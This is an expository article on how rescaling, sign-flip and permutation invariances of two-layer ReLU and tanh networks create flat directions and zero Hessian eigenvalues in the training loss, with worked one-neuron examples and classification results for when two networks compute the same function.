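# Rescaling and sign-flip invariances of two-layer neural networks, and the flat directions they create in the training loss

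## Two-layer networks and the shape of their training loss

A neural network is a function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from known answers on a set of examples. Different weights can give the same function. In many networks, doubling the weights going into an internal unit and halving the weight coming out of it leaves the output unchanged for every input. In others, reversing the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights has the same effect. Changes to the weights that preserve the function are called invariances of the network. They matter for studying where training ends up because they determine part of the shape of the loss as a function of the weights, whatever the data.

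A network with two layers of weights is enough to show all of this. Its formula is

f(x) = a₁ σ(w₁·x) + a₂ σ(w₂·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x).

The input x is a list of d numbers and the output is a single number. Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron. Neuron i has input weights w_i, a vector as long as x, and one output weight a_i. It computes the dot product w_i·x, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by a_i. Many networks also add a constant inside the activation, which the formula covers if every input has an extra coordinate that always equals 1. A network with m hidden neurons has m(d + 1) weights, so each choice of weights is a point in an m(d + 1)-dimensional space.

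### ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh

Without the activation function, the sum would be a linear function of x. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Leaky ReLU equals z for positive z and a small multiple of z, say 0.01z, for negative z. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), is a smooth S-shaped curve that increases from −1 to 1.

ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that a positive factor passes straight through it. For any c above 0,

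ReLU(cz) = max(cz, 0) = c max(z, 0) = c ReLU(z).

The same holds for leaky ReLU, since multiplying z by a positive number does not change which of the two slopes applies. Tanh is odd, meaning that a minus sign passes through it:

tanh(−z) = (e^(−z) − e^z)/(e^(−z) + e^z) = −tanh(z).

Each property allows a hidden neuron's weights to change without changing its contribution to the output. For ReLU, (a/c) ReLU(cw·x) = a ReLU(w·x) for any c > 0, so rescaling (w, a) to (cw, a/c) leaves the output the same. For tanh, (−a) tanh(−w·x) = a tanh(w·x), so flipping the signs of both w and a does too. ReLU lacks the sign-flip property, since ReLU(−1) is 0 and not −1, and tanh lacks the rescaling property, since doubling its argument from 1 to 2 raises its value only from 0.76 to 0.96. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these invariances along with those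 of linear layers, normalisation layers and the attention layers of language models.

### The loss, its slope and its curvature

Suppose there are n data points, each an input x_k with a target y_k. The squared training loss is

L = ½ Σ (f(x_k) − y_k)²,

with the sum running over the data points. The ½ is there only to cancel a 2 on differentiation. L depends on the weights through the network's outputs and in no other way, so any change of weights that preserves f also preserves L.

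The gradient of L is the vector of its first derivatives, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. It stops at a stationary point, which is a point where the gradient is zero.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss may have no gradient at a weight setting where w_i·x_k = 0 for some neuron and some data point. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, handle the kinks by taking the slope in each direction separately, and call a point stationary if no direction out of it has a negative slope. Training can reach these kinks even though they fill no volume in the space of weights. When Wu and colleagues trained 50 hidden neurons on five data points, a group of neurons settled at an angle where the dot product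 with one of the inputs was zero.

Where L is smooth, its second derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian H. At a stationary point, moving a small distance t along a unit vector v changes the loss by about ½t² (v·Hv), so v·Hv is the curvature in that direction. H has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue at a minimum is a common measure of the minimum's sharpness.

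A local minimum is a point with no lower loss anywhere nearby. A saddle is a stationary point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example x² − y², which rises from the origin along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis. The eigenvalues of the Hessian at a stationary point often determine which type it is. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle.

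If some eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero and none is negative, the eigenvalues do not determine whether a critical point is a minimum. For example, x⁴ and x³ both have zero slope and zero curvature at the origin, but only x⁴ has a minimum there. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is called a flat direction. The loss has no curvature along a flat direction, but it may still change through higher-order terms.

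### One neuron and one data point

The smallest useful example has one hidden neuron, a one-dimensional input and a single data point, x = 1 with target y = 1. The network is f(x) = a ReLU(wx). Keep w above 0. Then ReLU(w) = w, the output at the data point is aw, and

L = (aw − 1)²/2.

The partial derivatives are ∂L/∂a = (aw − 1)w and ∂L/∂w = (aw − 1)a. When w > 0, the first is zero only if aw = 1, which makes the second zero too. The stationary points with w > 0 therefore form the curve aw = 1, one branch of a hyperbola. The loss is zero on this curve and never negative, so every point on the curve is a minimum. Every point also gives the same function, because a ReLU(wx) = aw ReLU(x) = ReLU(x) for all x, not just for those in the data. The curve is a rescaling family, since multiplying w by c and dividing a by c, for all c > 0, takes any point on the curve to all the others. Mathematicians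 call such a family an orbit.

Now the curvature. Differentiating again gives

∂²L/∂a² = w², ∂²L/∂w² = a², ∂²L/∂a∂w = 2aw − 1.

On the curve, the mixed derivative equals 1, so with the weights in the order (a, w) the Hessian has rows (w², 1) and (1, a²). Its determinant is a²w² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, so the other is a² + w².

The points (a, w) = (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) give the same function, but the largest curvature of the loss is about fifty times larger at the second point. At (1, 1) the Hessian has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with eigenvalues 0 and 2. At (0.1, 10) it has rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01), with eigenvalues 0 and 100.01.

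A step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss from 0 to about 0.01 at (1, 1), but to about 0.5 at (0.1, 10), which is the loss of a network that outputs zero. The rise is larger at (0.1, 10) because the large w multiplies any error in a by ten. The classical convergence proofs for gradient descent, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Product-Stability*, need a step size below 2 divided by the sharpness. That limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (0.1, 10).

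The sharpness on the curve is smallest when a = w = 1, because aw = 1 gives a² + w² = (a − w)² + 2. The neuron is then balanced, meaning its input and output weights have equal size. The sharpness has no upper bound, since a² + w² grows without limit as w goes to infinity or to zero. None of this depends on the squared loss. Gan replaces it with a general function l of the product aw and finds that the sharpness at a minimum is l″(aw)(a² + w²), which is also unbounded along the curve. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) had already proved a similar result in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width. They showed that for a minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are minima of arbitrarily large sharpness that give the same function.

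The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (−a, w), which is tangent to the curve of zero loss. At (1, 1) this direction is (−1, 1). Moving along it in a straight line leads to (1 − t, 1 + t), where aw = 1 − t² and the loss is t⁴/2. The loss rises because the curve bends away from the line, but it rises as the fourth power of t, so the loss has zero curvature in this direction at (1, 1).

More data would not remove this flat direction. If we add a second data point at x = 0.5 with target 0.7, no network of this form can fit both points exactly, but the loss still depends only on aw, and its minima still form a curve, now aw = 1.08. The activation function makes the flat direction unavoidable, and the data determine only where the curve lies.

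### The same example with tanh

With tanh in place of ReLU and the same data point, the loss is L = (a tanh(w) − 1)²/2. One minimum is at w = 1 and a = 1/tanh(1), about 1.313. The sign flip (a, w) → (−a, −w) takes it to (−1.313, −1), which gives the same output for every x. With ReLU, the flip can change the loss. It takes the minimum at (1, 1) to (−1, −1), where the neuron's output at the data point is −ReLU(−1) = 0 and the loss is ½.

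The sign flip cannot be made gradually, as rescaling can by varying c, and in this example no other zero-loss path joins the two points. Any continuous path from w = 1 to w = −1 has to cross w = 0, where the output is zero and the loss is ½. The straight path crosses at the origin, halfway between the two minima. The gradient vanishes there and the Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle. More generally, Zhao and colleagues explain that continuous symmetries enlarge a minimum into a connected set, while discrete symmetries make separate copies of it.

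The sign-flipped copies have the same curvature. When the network fits its one data point exactly, each entry of the Hessian is a product of two first derivatives of the output, here tanh(w) and a(1 − tanh²(w)). The flip reverses the sign of both derivatives, so the products don't change, and both minima have sharpness 0.88. In a wider network, flipping a single neuron does change the signs of some entries of the Hessian, but the eigenvalues stay the same because a flip is a reflection of the weight space, which preserves lengths and angles. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) treats flips as reflections for networks of any depth. A rescaling stretches some axes and squeezes others, which is why it raised the sharpness from 2 to 100.01.

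A zero eigenvalue does not by itself show that a network has a continuous invariance. The tanh minimum also has a zero eigenvalue, and the equation a tanh(w) = 1 describes a curve on each side of w = 0, but the network's function changes along each curve. At w = 1 the network's output for x = 0.5 is 0.61, and at w = 2, with a adjusted to keep fitting the data point at x = 1, it is 0.79. This flat direction exists because there are two weights and only one data point. A second data point at x = 0.5 with target 0.61 would leave a single point on that side, near w = 1, and its flipped copy on the other. Zhao and colleagues call changes of this kind data-dependent symmetries because they preserve the output on particular inputs but not necessarily on others.

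### What analysts want from a stationary point

Someone who has found a stationary point of a real network usually wants to know whether it is a minimum or a saddle that training could still leave, and how sharp it is. Often they also want to know whether training would have reached it. Rescaling makes the first two questions harder to answer. It gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue for every active hidden neuron, so a test that requires all eigenvalues to be positive can never succeed. It also lets the sharpness take almost any value without changing the function. Zero eigenvalues are common in practice. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes trained networks in which most eigenvalues are near zero and a few are large and separate from the rest, and argues that the symmetries of the weights do not explain the whole pattern.

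But the invariances also help, because they are known before training starts. An analyst can write down the flat directions they force from the weights alone and set those directions aside. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) does this by measuring curvature only across rescaling families, never along them. Rescaling by a fixed c is also continuous and reversible and leaves the loss unchanged, so it carries minima to minima and saddles to saddles. In the ReLU example, checking whether (1, 1) is a minimum or a saddle therefore gives the answer for (0.1, 10) and the rest of the family.

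## Which rescalings and sign changes leave a network's function unchanged

To list a network's invariances, start with one hidden neuron, a σ(w·x), and ask which other weights give the same function of x. Suppose (w′, a′) does, and that the function is not constant. Moving x at right angles to w does not change a σ(w·x), and moving it at right angles to w′ does not change a′ σ(w′·x). If w and w′ pointed along different lines, combining the two kinds of move would reach every x, and the function would be constant after all. So w′ = cw for some number c other than 0. Write z for w·x. What remains is to find every c for which

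σ(cz) = k σ(z) for all z,

where k is a number that does not depend on z. For each such c, replacing (w, a) by (cw, a/k) leaves the function unchanged.

### The sign rule for two-slope activations

ReLU and leaky ReLU both belong to the family of activations that Wu and colleagues study, which have one slope on each side of zero:

ρ(z) = α⁺z for z above 0, and ρ(z) = α⁻z for z below 0.

For ReLU, α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 0. No activation outside this family is positively homogeneous. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. If σ is positively homogeneous, factoring out z gives σ(z) = z σ(1) for positive z, and factoring out −z gives σ(z) = −z σ(−1) for negative z. Both halves of the graph are therefore straight lines through the origin.

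Because ρ is positively homogeneous, every positive factor works, with k = c. A negative c moves z to the other side of zero, where the other slope applies. For z above 0 the condition becomes α⁻cz = kα⁺z, and for z below 0 it becomes α⁺cz = kα⁻z. Hence

cα⁻ = kα⁺ and cα⁺ = kα⁻.

Multiply the first equation by α⁻ and the second by α⁺. The right-hand sides are then equal, so c(α⁻)² = c(α⁺)², and since c is not 0,

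(α⁺)² = (α⁻)².

A negative factor c can leave the network's function unchanged only if the two slopes have the same size. If α⁺ = α⁻, the activation is linear and k = c, so the output weight becomes a/c and changes sign along with the input weights. If α⁺ = −α⁻, the activation is a multiple of the absolute value and k = −c = |c|, so the output weight becomes a/|c| and keeps its sign. ReLU and leaky ReLU have slopes of different sizes, so negative factors don't work for them. Wu and colleagues assume that the two slopes differ, which excludes the linear case but not the absolute value, so their results also cover an activation that allows sign flips.

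### Other activations

If the activation is ReLU raised to a power p, then ReLU(cz)^p = c^p ReLU(z)^p for positive c. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged if its output weight a is replaced by a/c^p. With p = 2, for example, doubling the input weights requires dividing the output weight by four. This rescaling doesn't work for negative c, because the activation is zero for negative inputs but not for positive ones.

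Suppose tanh(cz) = k tanh(z) for every z. As z grows without limit, tanh(z) approaches 1. If c is positive, tanh(cz) also approaches 1, so k = 1. Then tanh(cz) = tanh(z), and because tanh never takes the same value twice, c = 1. If c is negative, tanh(cz) approaches −1, so k = −1, and the same argument gives c = −1.

| Activation | Factors c that work for one neuron | New output weight |
|---|---|---|
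| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any c > 0 | a/c |
| Linear | any c except 0 | a/c |
| Absolute value | any c except 0 | a divided by the absolute value of c |
| ReLU to the power p | any c > 0 | a/c^p |
| tanh | 1 and −1 | a/c |
| GELU, softplus, sigmoid | 1 only | a |

GELU and softplus are smooth functions shaped much like ReLU, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. GELU does not allow rescaling, because GELU(2) is 1.95 while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Theiss and colleagues checked all 21 scalar activations in the neural-network module of JAX, a widely used programming library, and found that only ReLU, leaky ReLU and the identity were positively homogeneous.

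### Reordering the neurons

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged for any activation, because the output is a sum over hidden neurons and the order of the terms doesn't matter. Ten neurons can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. With tanh, flipping the signs of all of a neuron's weights also leaves the function unchanged, so there are typically 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings for the same function. Neither reordering neurons nor flipping signs can be done gradually.

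Multiplying the input weights by an invertible matrix makes each new neuron's input weights a weighted sum of the old neurons' input weights. If the activation is linear, the output weights can undo any such matrix, so the network's function stays the same. With ReLU, they can undo only some of these matrices. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) gives a procedure that uses elementary properties of an activation to find all the matrices that the output weights can undo. For ReLU, these are the products of a permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons, and a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which rescales them. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for GELU and the sigmoid, too, every such matrix is a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix.

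These matrices work at every weight setting. Some weight settings have further invariances of their own.

### Joint flips in ReLU networks

A single ReLU neuron has no sign flip, but several can sometimes flip together. To see how, write the biases separately:

f(x) = C + Σ a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i).

Each neuron has a bias b_i, and C is an output bias. Rescaling multiplies b_i by c along with w_i and leaves C alone.

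For every z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

If z is positive the second term is zero, and if z is negative the first term is zero and the second contributes −(−z) = z. Setting z = w_i·x + b_i and multiplying by a_i gives

a_i ReLU(w_i·x + b_i) = a_i ReLU(−w_i·x − b_i) + a_i(w_i·x + b_i).

So reversing the signs of w_i and b_i, while keeping a_i, takes the linear function a_i(w_i·x + b_i) away from the output. The kink stays where w_i·x + b_i = 0, and the slope still changes by the same amount across it. Flipping every neuron in a set takes away

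(Σ a_i w_i)·x + Σ a_i b_i,

with both sums running over the set. If Σ a_i w_i = 0, only the constant Σ a_i b_i is missing, and adding it to C restores the function. Without an output bias, Σ a_i b_i would have to be zero as well.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three neurons, all with output weight 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

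The input weights are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to zero. The biases add up to −4, so the output bias changes from −6 to −10, and the flipped network is

g(x) = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

At the origin, all three neurons of f are off, so f outputs −6. All three neurons of g are on, so g outputs 2 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −6. At (3, 0), f has only its first neuron on and outputs 1 − 6 = −5, while g has only its second and third neurons on and outputs 4 + 1 − 10 = −5.

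No rescaling or reordering turns f into g, since both keep the direction of every neuron's input weights. Nor do joint flips depend on the network having more neurons than it needs. Theiss and colleagues use the tent function

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Here the products a_i w_i are 1, −2 and 1, and the products a_i b_i are 1, 0 and −1. Both sums are zero, so all three neurons can flip without any output bias. The tent has three kinks and a ReLU neuron with one input has at most one, so no smaller network computes it.

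The condition Σ a_i w_i = 0 survives rescaling, because (a_i/c)(c w_i) = a_i w_i. It is also the same for other two-slope activations. For these

ρ(z) − ρ(−z) = (α⁺ + α⁻)z,

so the only difference is that C changes by (α⁺ + α⁻) Σ a_i b_i. For the absolute value, α⁺ + α⁻ = 0, no linear function goes missing, and each neuron can flip by itself, in agreement with the sign rule.

Joint flips do not require positive homogeneity. Theiss and colleagues show that GELU and softplus satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Networks with these activations therefore have joint flips, even though they have no rescaling. The sigmoid satisfies σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), so a single neuron can flip if its output weight also changes sign and C increases by a.

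*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) defines hidden symmetries as invariances other than reordering and rescaling, which would include joint flips. By one of its lemmas, taken from a 2020 theorem by Rolnick and Kording, a network should have no hidden symmetries if the kinks of its different neurons cross in certain ways. Ramakrishnan's three-neuron network meets these conditions but has a joint flip. Ramakrishnan concludes that the conditions can at best rule out hidden symmetries that lead to nearby weight settings, and only conjectures that they do.

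### Is the list complete for tanh?

In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992), Héctor Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, and neither has neurons that could be removed without changing that function, then they differ only by reordering and sign flips. In 1993 Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen extended the result to deeper tanh networks, for transformations that apply to all weight settings and have a power series.

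A two-layer tanh network is in reduced form if every neuron has nonzero input weights and a nonzero output weight, and no two neurons have input weights and biases that are equal or exact negatives of each other. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) prove that these are exactly the networks for which every small change of the weights changes the function to first order. They prove this for any depth and contrast it with ReLU networks, where some weight changes, namely rescalings, always leave the function unchanged.

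A reduced tanh network can be identified, up to reordering and sign flips, from its outputs at finitely many input points. For almost every choice of 2P + 1 points, any two such networks with P weights, counting biases, that agree on those points are the same up to these changes. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has P = 13, so almost any 27 input points suffice.

### Is the list complete for ReLU?

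Sussmann's result made it natural to expect that a reduced ReLU network would be unique up to reordering and rescaling. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, started from that hypothesis and found that it needed adjusting. Their counterexample has six neurons, each active on a different region of the plane:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y).

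The three pairs of neurons compute x, y and −(x + y), which sum to zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere even though no two of its neurons are positive multiples of each other. Two of these neurons with opposite input weights can combine to give a linear function, which tanh neurons cannot do.

Petzka and colleagues then proved a corrected statement about two ReLU networks that compute the same function, where neither network has idle neurons and the neurons within each network have their kinks in different places. If neither network contains a set of neurons with Σ a_i w_i = 0, then reordering and rescaling turn one network into the other. A joint flip is possible exactly when such a set exists.

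Ramakrishnan's classification, from April 2026, covers all weight settings, including those with superfluous neurons. Three degenerate cases come first:

- If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights and bias can take any values, which matters for stationary points of this kind.
- If two neurons have parallel input weights and biases, with (w₂, b₂) = λ(w₁, b₁) for some positive λ, only the combination a₁ + λa₂ affects the function. Read in the other direction, this splits one neuron into two parallel copies.
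- If a neuron's input weights are zero, it contributes the constant a σ(b), which the output bias can absorb.

Similar cases arise with almost any activation, but the two neurons' input weights and biases can differ by a factor λ only if the activation is positively homogeneous. For a general activation, the two neurons must have identical input weights and biases.

Ramakrishnan removes this freedom by reducing every network to a minimal form. The procedure adds the output of constant neurons to the output bias, replaces neurons with zero output weight by blanks, and merges parallel neurons. It then rescales each remaining neuron so that its output weight is 1 or −1, and sorts the neurons. For example, a network without biases might have three neurons with output weights 2, 3 and −1 and input weights (4, 4, 4), (1, 1, 1) and (5, 2, 1). The first two neurons are parallel, and since 2 × 4 +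 3 × 1 = 11, they merge into one neuron with output weight 1 and input weights (11, 11, 11). The third neuron already has output weight −1, and the minimal form has one blank.

Two networks with the same minimal form compute the same function. To find out when networks with different minimal forms do so, Ramakrishnan subtracts one from the other and reduces the combined network. The functions agree exactly when what remains consists of pairs

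ReLU(u_j·x + v_j) − ReLU(−u_j·x − v_j)

plus a constant D, with Σ u_j = 0 and Σ v_j + D = 0. Each pair equals u_j·x + v_j, so these conditions make the total zero. For f and g above, the subtraction leaves three such pairs and the constant −6 + 10 = 4, while the v_j add up to −4.

The proof that nothing else can remain uses the kink in each ReLU neuron's output, where its slope changes abruptly. If two networks compute the same function, their difference is zero and has no kinks. Other neurons must therefore cancel each neuron's kink, which they can do only if their own kinks lie in the same place. Parallel neurons have already been merged, so only a neuron with opposite input weights could do this. Earlier complete classifications relied on smooth activations with power series, while this argument works because ReLU has no power series.

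Two networks with several outputs compute the same function exactly when they pass this test for each output. Because the outputs share the hidden neurons, a set of neurons can flip only if Σ a_i w_i = 0 holds with each output's weights a_i. Joint flips therefore become rarer as the number of outputs grows.

### How common the exceptions are

Most weight settings have no invariances beyond reordering and rescaling. Ramakrishnan proves this for settings that meet three conditions: no output weight is zero, no two neurons have input weights and biases that are multiples of each other, and no sum of the vectors a_i w_i is zero, for any choice of neurons and signs. The last condition is stricter than the one Petzka and colleagues use, which concerns sums without sign changes, but only one of the two networks being compared has to satisfy it. Settings that violate any of the conditions satisfy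 certain polynomial equations. The settings that meet all three are therefore dense (there is one arbitrarily close to any given setting), and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the conditions with probability one.

But training does not draw weights at random. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with 50 neurons and five data points, most of the neurons that responded to the data had input weights that clustered around a few directions early in training, so the weights within each cluster were nearly parallel. Petzka and colleagues also warn that a degenerate case can have effects even when it holds only approximately. For example, if Σ a_i w_i is small but not zero, a joint flip changes the function by a linear term with a small slope.

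Theiss and colleagues give a test for whether two ReLU networks compute the same function, without searching for a chain of flips and rescalings between them. It uses the identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. Each kink has a total, which is the sum of a_i times the length of the vector (w_i, b_i) over the neurons that have their kink there. The leftover function is half the sum of a_i(w_i·x + b_i) over all neurons, plus any constants. The networks are equivalent exactly when their totals agree at every kink and their leftover functions agree. Ramakrishnan's f and g are equivalent because both have totals √6, √2 and √2 and a leftover of −8, which is −4/2 − 6 for f and 4/2 − 10 for g.

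All these results for ReLU compare functions on every possible input. If the inputs are restricted, more weight changes can leave the function the same on those inputs. For example, when a layer receives only non-negative numbers, a neuron with positive input weights and no bias is linear, because ReLU leaves non-negative values unchanged. Petzka and colleagues show that the weights of two such neurons, which occur in the later layers of deep networks, can be mixed without changing the network's function. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training inputs, so it allows still more changes. In the five-point experiment, any neuron whose input weights pointed at an angle between 3.93 and 5.67 radians gave zero on all five inputs. Its input weights could change within that range without affecting the loss, although the network's output on other inputs would change.

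## Why these invariances produce flat directions

In the one-neuron example, the Hessian at each minimum had a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the rescaling family. The same is true for every hidden neuron with a positively homogeneous activation, regardless of the data or the number of other neurons. The proof involves differentiating twice and uses only the fact that rescaling leaves the loss unchanged.

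### The slope along a rescaling family

Pick one hidden neuron with weights (w, a) and hold all the others fixed. For every c above 0,

L(cw, a/c) = L(w, a).

The right-hand side does not depend on c, so the left-hand side has zero derivative with respect to c. At c = 1, the input weights cw change at the rate w, and the output weight a/c changes at the rate −a. The chain rule then gives

w·∇_w L = a ∂_a L,

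where ∇_w L is the vector of derivatives with respect to the neuron's input weights. This holds wherever the loss is differentiable, not only at stationary points. In the one-neuron example, both sides equal (aw − 1)aw.

Let v = (w, −a), with zeros for all other neurons' weights. This vector is tangent to the rescaling family, and the identity means that the gradient is perpendicular to v. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance ‖w‖² − a² constant for the same reason. If the activation is ReLU to the power p, the tangent is (w, −pa) and the identity becomes w·∇_w L = pa ∂_a L.

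### The curvature along it

Since the identity holds at all nearby weight settings too, we can differentiate it again, this time with respect to the weights. Write H_ww, H_wa and H_aa for the second derivatives of L with respect to w twice, w and a, and a twice. Differentiating w·∇_w L − a ∂_a L = 0 with respect to w and then with respect to a gives

H_ww w − a H_wa = −∇_w L,

w·H_wa − a H_aa = ∂_a L.

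The left-hand sides are the entries of Hv for this neuron. For any other neuron's weights, the same calculation gives zero. Therefore

Hv = (−∇_w L, ∂_a L),

with zeros elsewhere. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so Hv = 0, and v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.

Away from stationary points the curvature along v need not be zero. Taking the dot product with v and using the first identity,

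v·Hv = −w·∇_w L − a ∂_a L = −2a ∂_a L.

Dividing v·Hv by ‖w‖² + a² gives the curvature along a unit vector. In the one-neuron example with w = 2 and a = 1, the output at the data point is 2 instead of 1, so ∂_a L = 2 and v·Hv = −4. The loss curves downwards along v even though it equals ½ everywhere on the rescaling family. With w = 1 and a = 0.5, the output is too small, and v·Hv = ½.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, state the identity for any continuous invariance and illustrate it with the function (x² + y² − 1)², which does not change under rotation about the origin. Its minima form the circle of radius 1. At (1, 0) the tangent to this circle points along the y-axis, and the curvature in that direction is zero. At (2, 0) the tangent to the circle of radius 2 points in the same direction, but the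 curvature is 12 because a straight step along the tangent leads slightly outwards, where the function is larger.

For the squared loss, we can also see which part of the Hessian produces the curvature along v. Write r_k = f(x_k) − y_k for the error on data point k. Then

H = Σ ∇f(x_k) ∇f(x_k)ᵀ + Σ r_k ∇²f(x_k),

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. The first sum is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. Rescaling leaves every output unchanged, so ∇f(x_k)·v = 0 for each data point, and the Gauss–Newton matrix sends v to zero at every weight setting. Any curvature along v comes from the second sum, which vanishes when the network fits the data exactly.

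### A straight step leaves the family

A step of size t along v changes the weights to ((1 + t)w, (1 − t)a). Staying on the rescaling family would require dividing a by 1 + t, which is not quite the same as multiplying it by 1 − t. For t between −1 and 1, the neuron's contribution to the output becomes

(1 − t)a σ((1 + t)w·x) = (1 − t²) a σ(w·x).

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) make this calculation in *Flat oceans* to show that a tangent to a rescaling family is generally not a straight line of constant output. The contribution shrinks by a fraction t², and the squared loss changes by exactly

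−t² a ∂_a L + ½ t⁴ Σ (a σ(w·x_k))².

The t² term is the curvature term found above. It is zero at a stationary point, so the loss rises in proportion to t⁴, as in the one-neuron example.

This formula holds even at ReLU kinks, where the loss can have no gradient. For t between −1 and 1, the step changes the length of w but not its direction, so w·x_k keeps its sign or stays zero. The derivative ∂_a L always exists, because the output is linear in a. At a stationary point in Wu and colleagues' sense, this derivative must be zero, since otherwise either raising or lowering a would give a negative slope. The loss therefore has zero curvature along v at such a point, even where the Hessian does not exist.

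Kinks can also make a measured Hessian differ from the Hessian of the expected loss. Arjevani considers the average of ReLU(X − w) when X has a standard normal distribution. This average is a smooth function of w, and its second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.40. But for any single value of X, ReLU(X − w) is piecewise linear in w, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Software that differentiates each sample and then averages will therefore return zero, however many samples it uses. This problem does not affect the forced flat directions, because rescaling preserves the loss on each sample as well as the expected loss, and the same argument applies to both.

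### Counting the forced flat directions

Every hidden neuron whose weights are not all zero has its own vector v. The vectors of different neurons are perpendicular because their nonzero entries are in different places. A two-layer network with m such neurons and m(d + 1) weights therefore has m forced flat directions at a stationary point, or one for every d + 1 weights. For images with 784 pixels, that is one for every 785 weights. A network with several outputs still has one forced flat direction per neuron, because rescaling must divide all of a neuron's output weights by the same c.

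*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) shows that, within a broad class of transformations, no other invariance forces more flat directions. The class consists of maps that apply to the whole weight space, always preserve the network's function, and are smooth enough that their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere. For ReLU and leaky ReLU, the paper proves that every such map is a combination of rescaling and reordering. Joint flips are not a counterexample, since they preserve the function only at weight settings where Σ a_i w_i = 0.

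Deng and colleagues also show that the same count appears when we measure the size of the set of functions the network can compute. Suppose the weights are bounded, and we want a finite list of functions such that every function the network can compute is within δ of one on the list. If the network has S weights and H hidden neurons, the length of the shortest list grows like (1/δ)^(S − H), not (1/δ)^S. For the two-layer network, S − H = m(d + 1) − m = md, so each neuron has d + 1 weights but effectively only d adjustable numbers.

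At a stationary point where the Hessian exists, at least m of its eigenvalues are zero, and the dataset can add more. For example, if a network with one output fits n data points exactly, the Hessian is a sum of n terms ∇f(x_k) ∇f(x_k)ᵀ, so at most n eigenvalues are nonzero. With 100 neurons, 10 inputs and 500 data points, at least 600 of the 1,100 eigenvalues are zero, and rescaling accounts for 100 of them.

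### What sign flips give instead

Sign flips and swaps of neurons have no continuous factor c to differentiate with respect to, so they don't force any flat directions. A tanh network can have a minimum where every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive. But flips and swaps do restrict the gradient at weight settings they leave unchanged.

Let θ stand for all the weights of a tanh network, and let S be the flip that reverses the input and output weights of one neuron. Differentiating L(Sθ) = L(θ) with respect to θ gives

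S∇L(Sθ) = ∇L(θ).

The sign flip S, which negates a tanh neuron's weights w and a, leaves θ unchanged only when w = 0 and a = 0. At such a point, S∇L(θ) = ∇L(θ), so each gradient component for that neuron equals its own negative and must be zero. Gradient descent therefore doesn't move the neuron's weights away from zero.

A point that is stationary within this set is therefore stationary overall. Adding a neuron with zero weights to a network with m − 1 tanh neurons at any stationary point gives a stationary point of a network with m neurons. Gradient descent that starts in the set stays in it, apart from rounding errors. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) report in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* that Ziyin proved this in 2024 for mirror symmetries in general, and also proved that the Hessian splits into separate blocks at these points.

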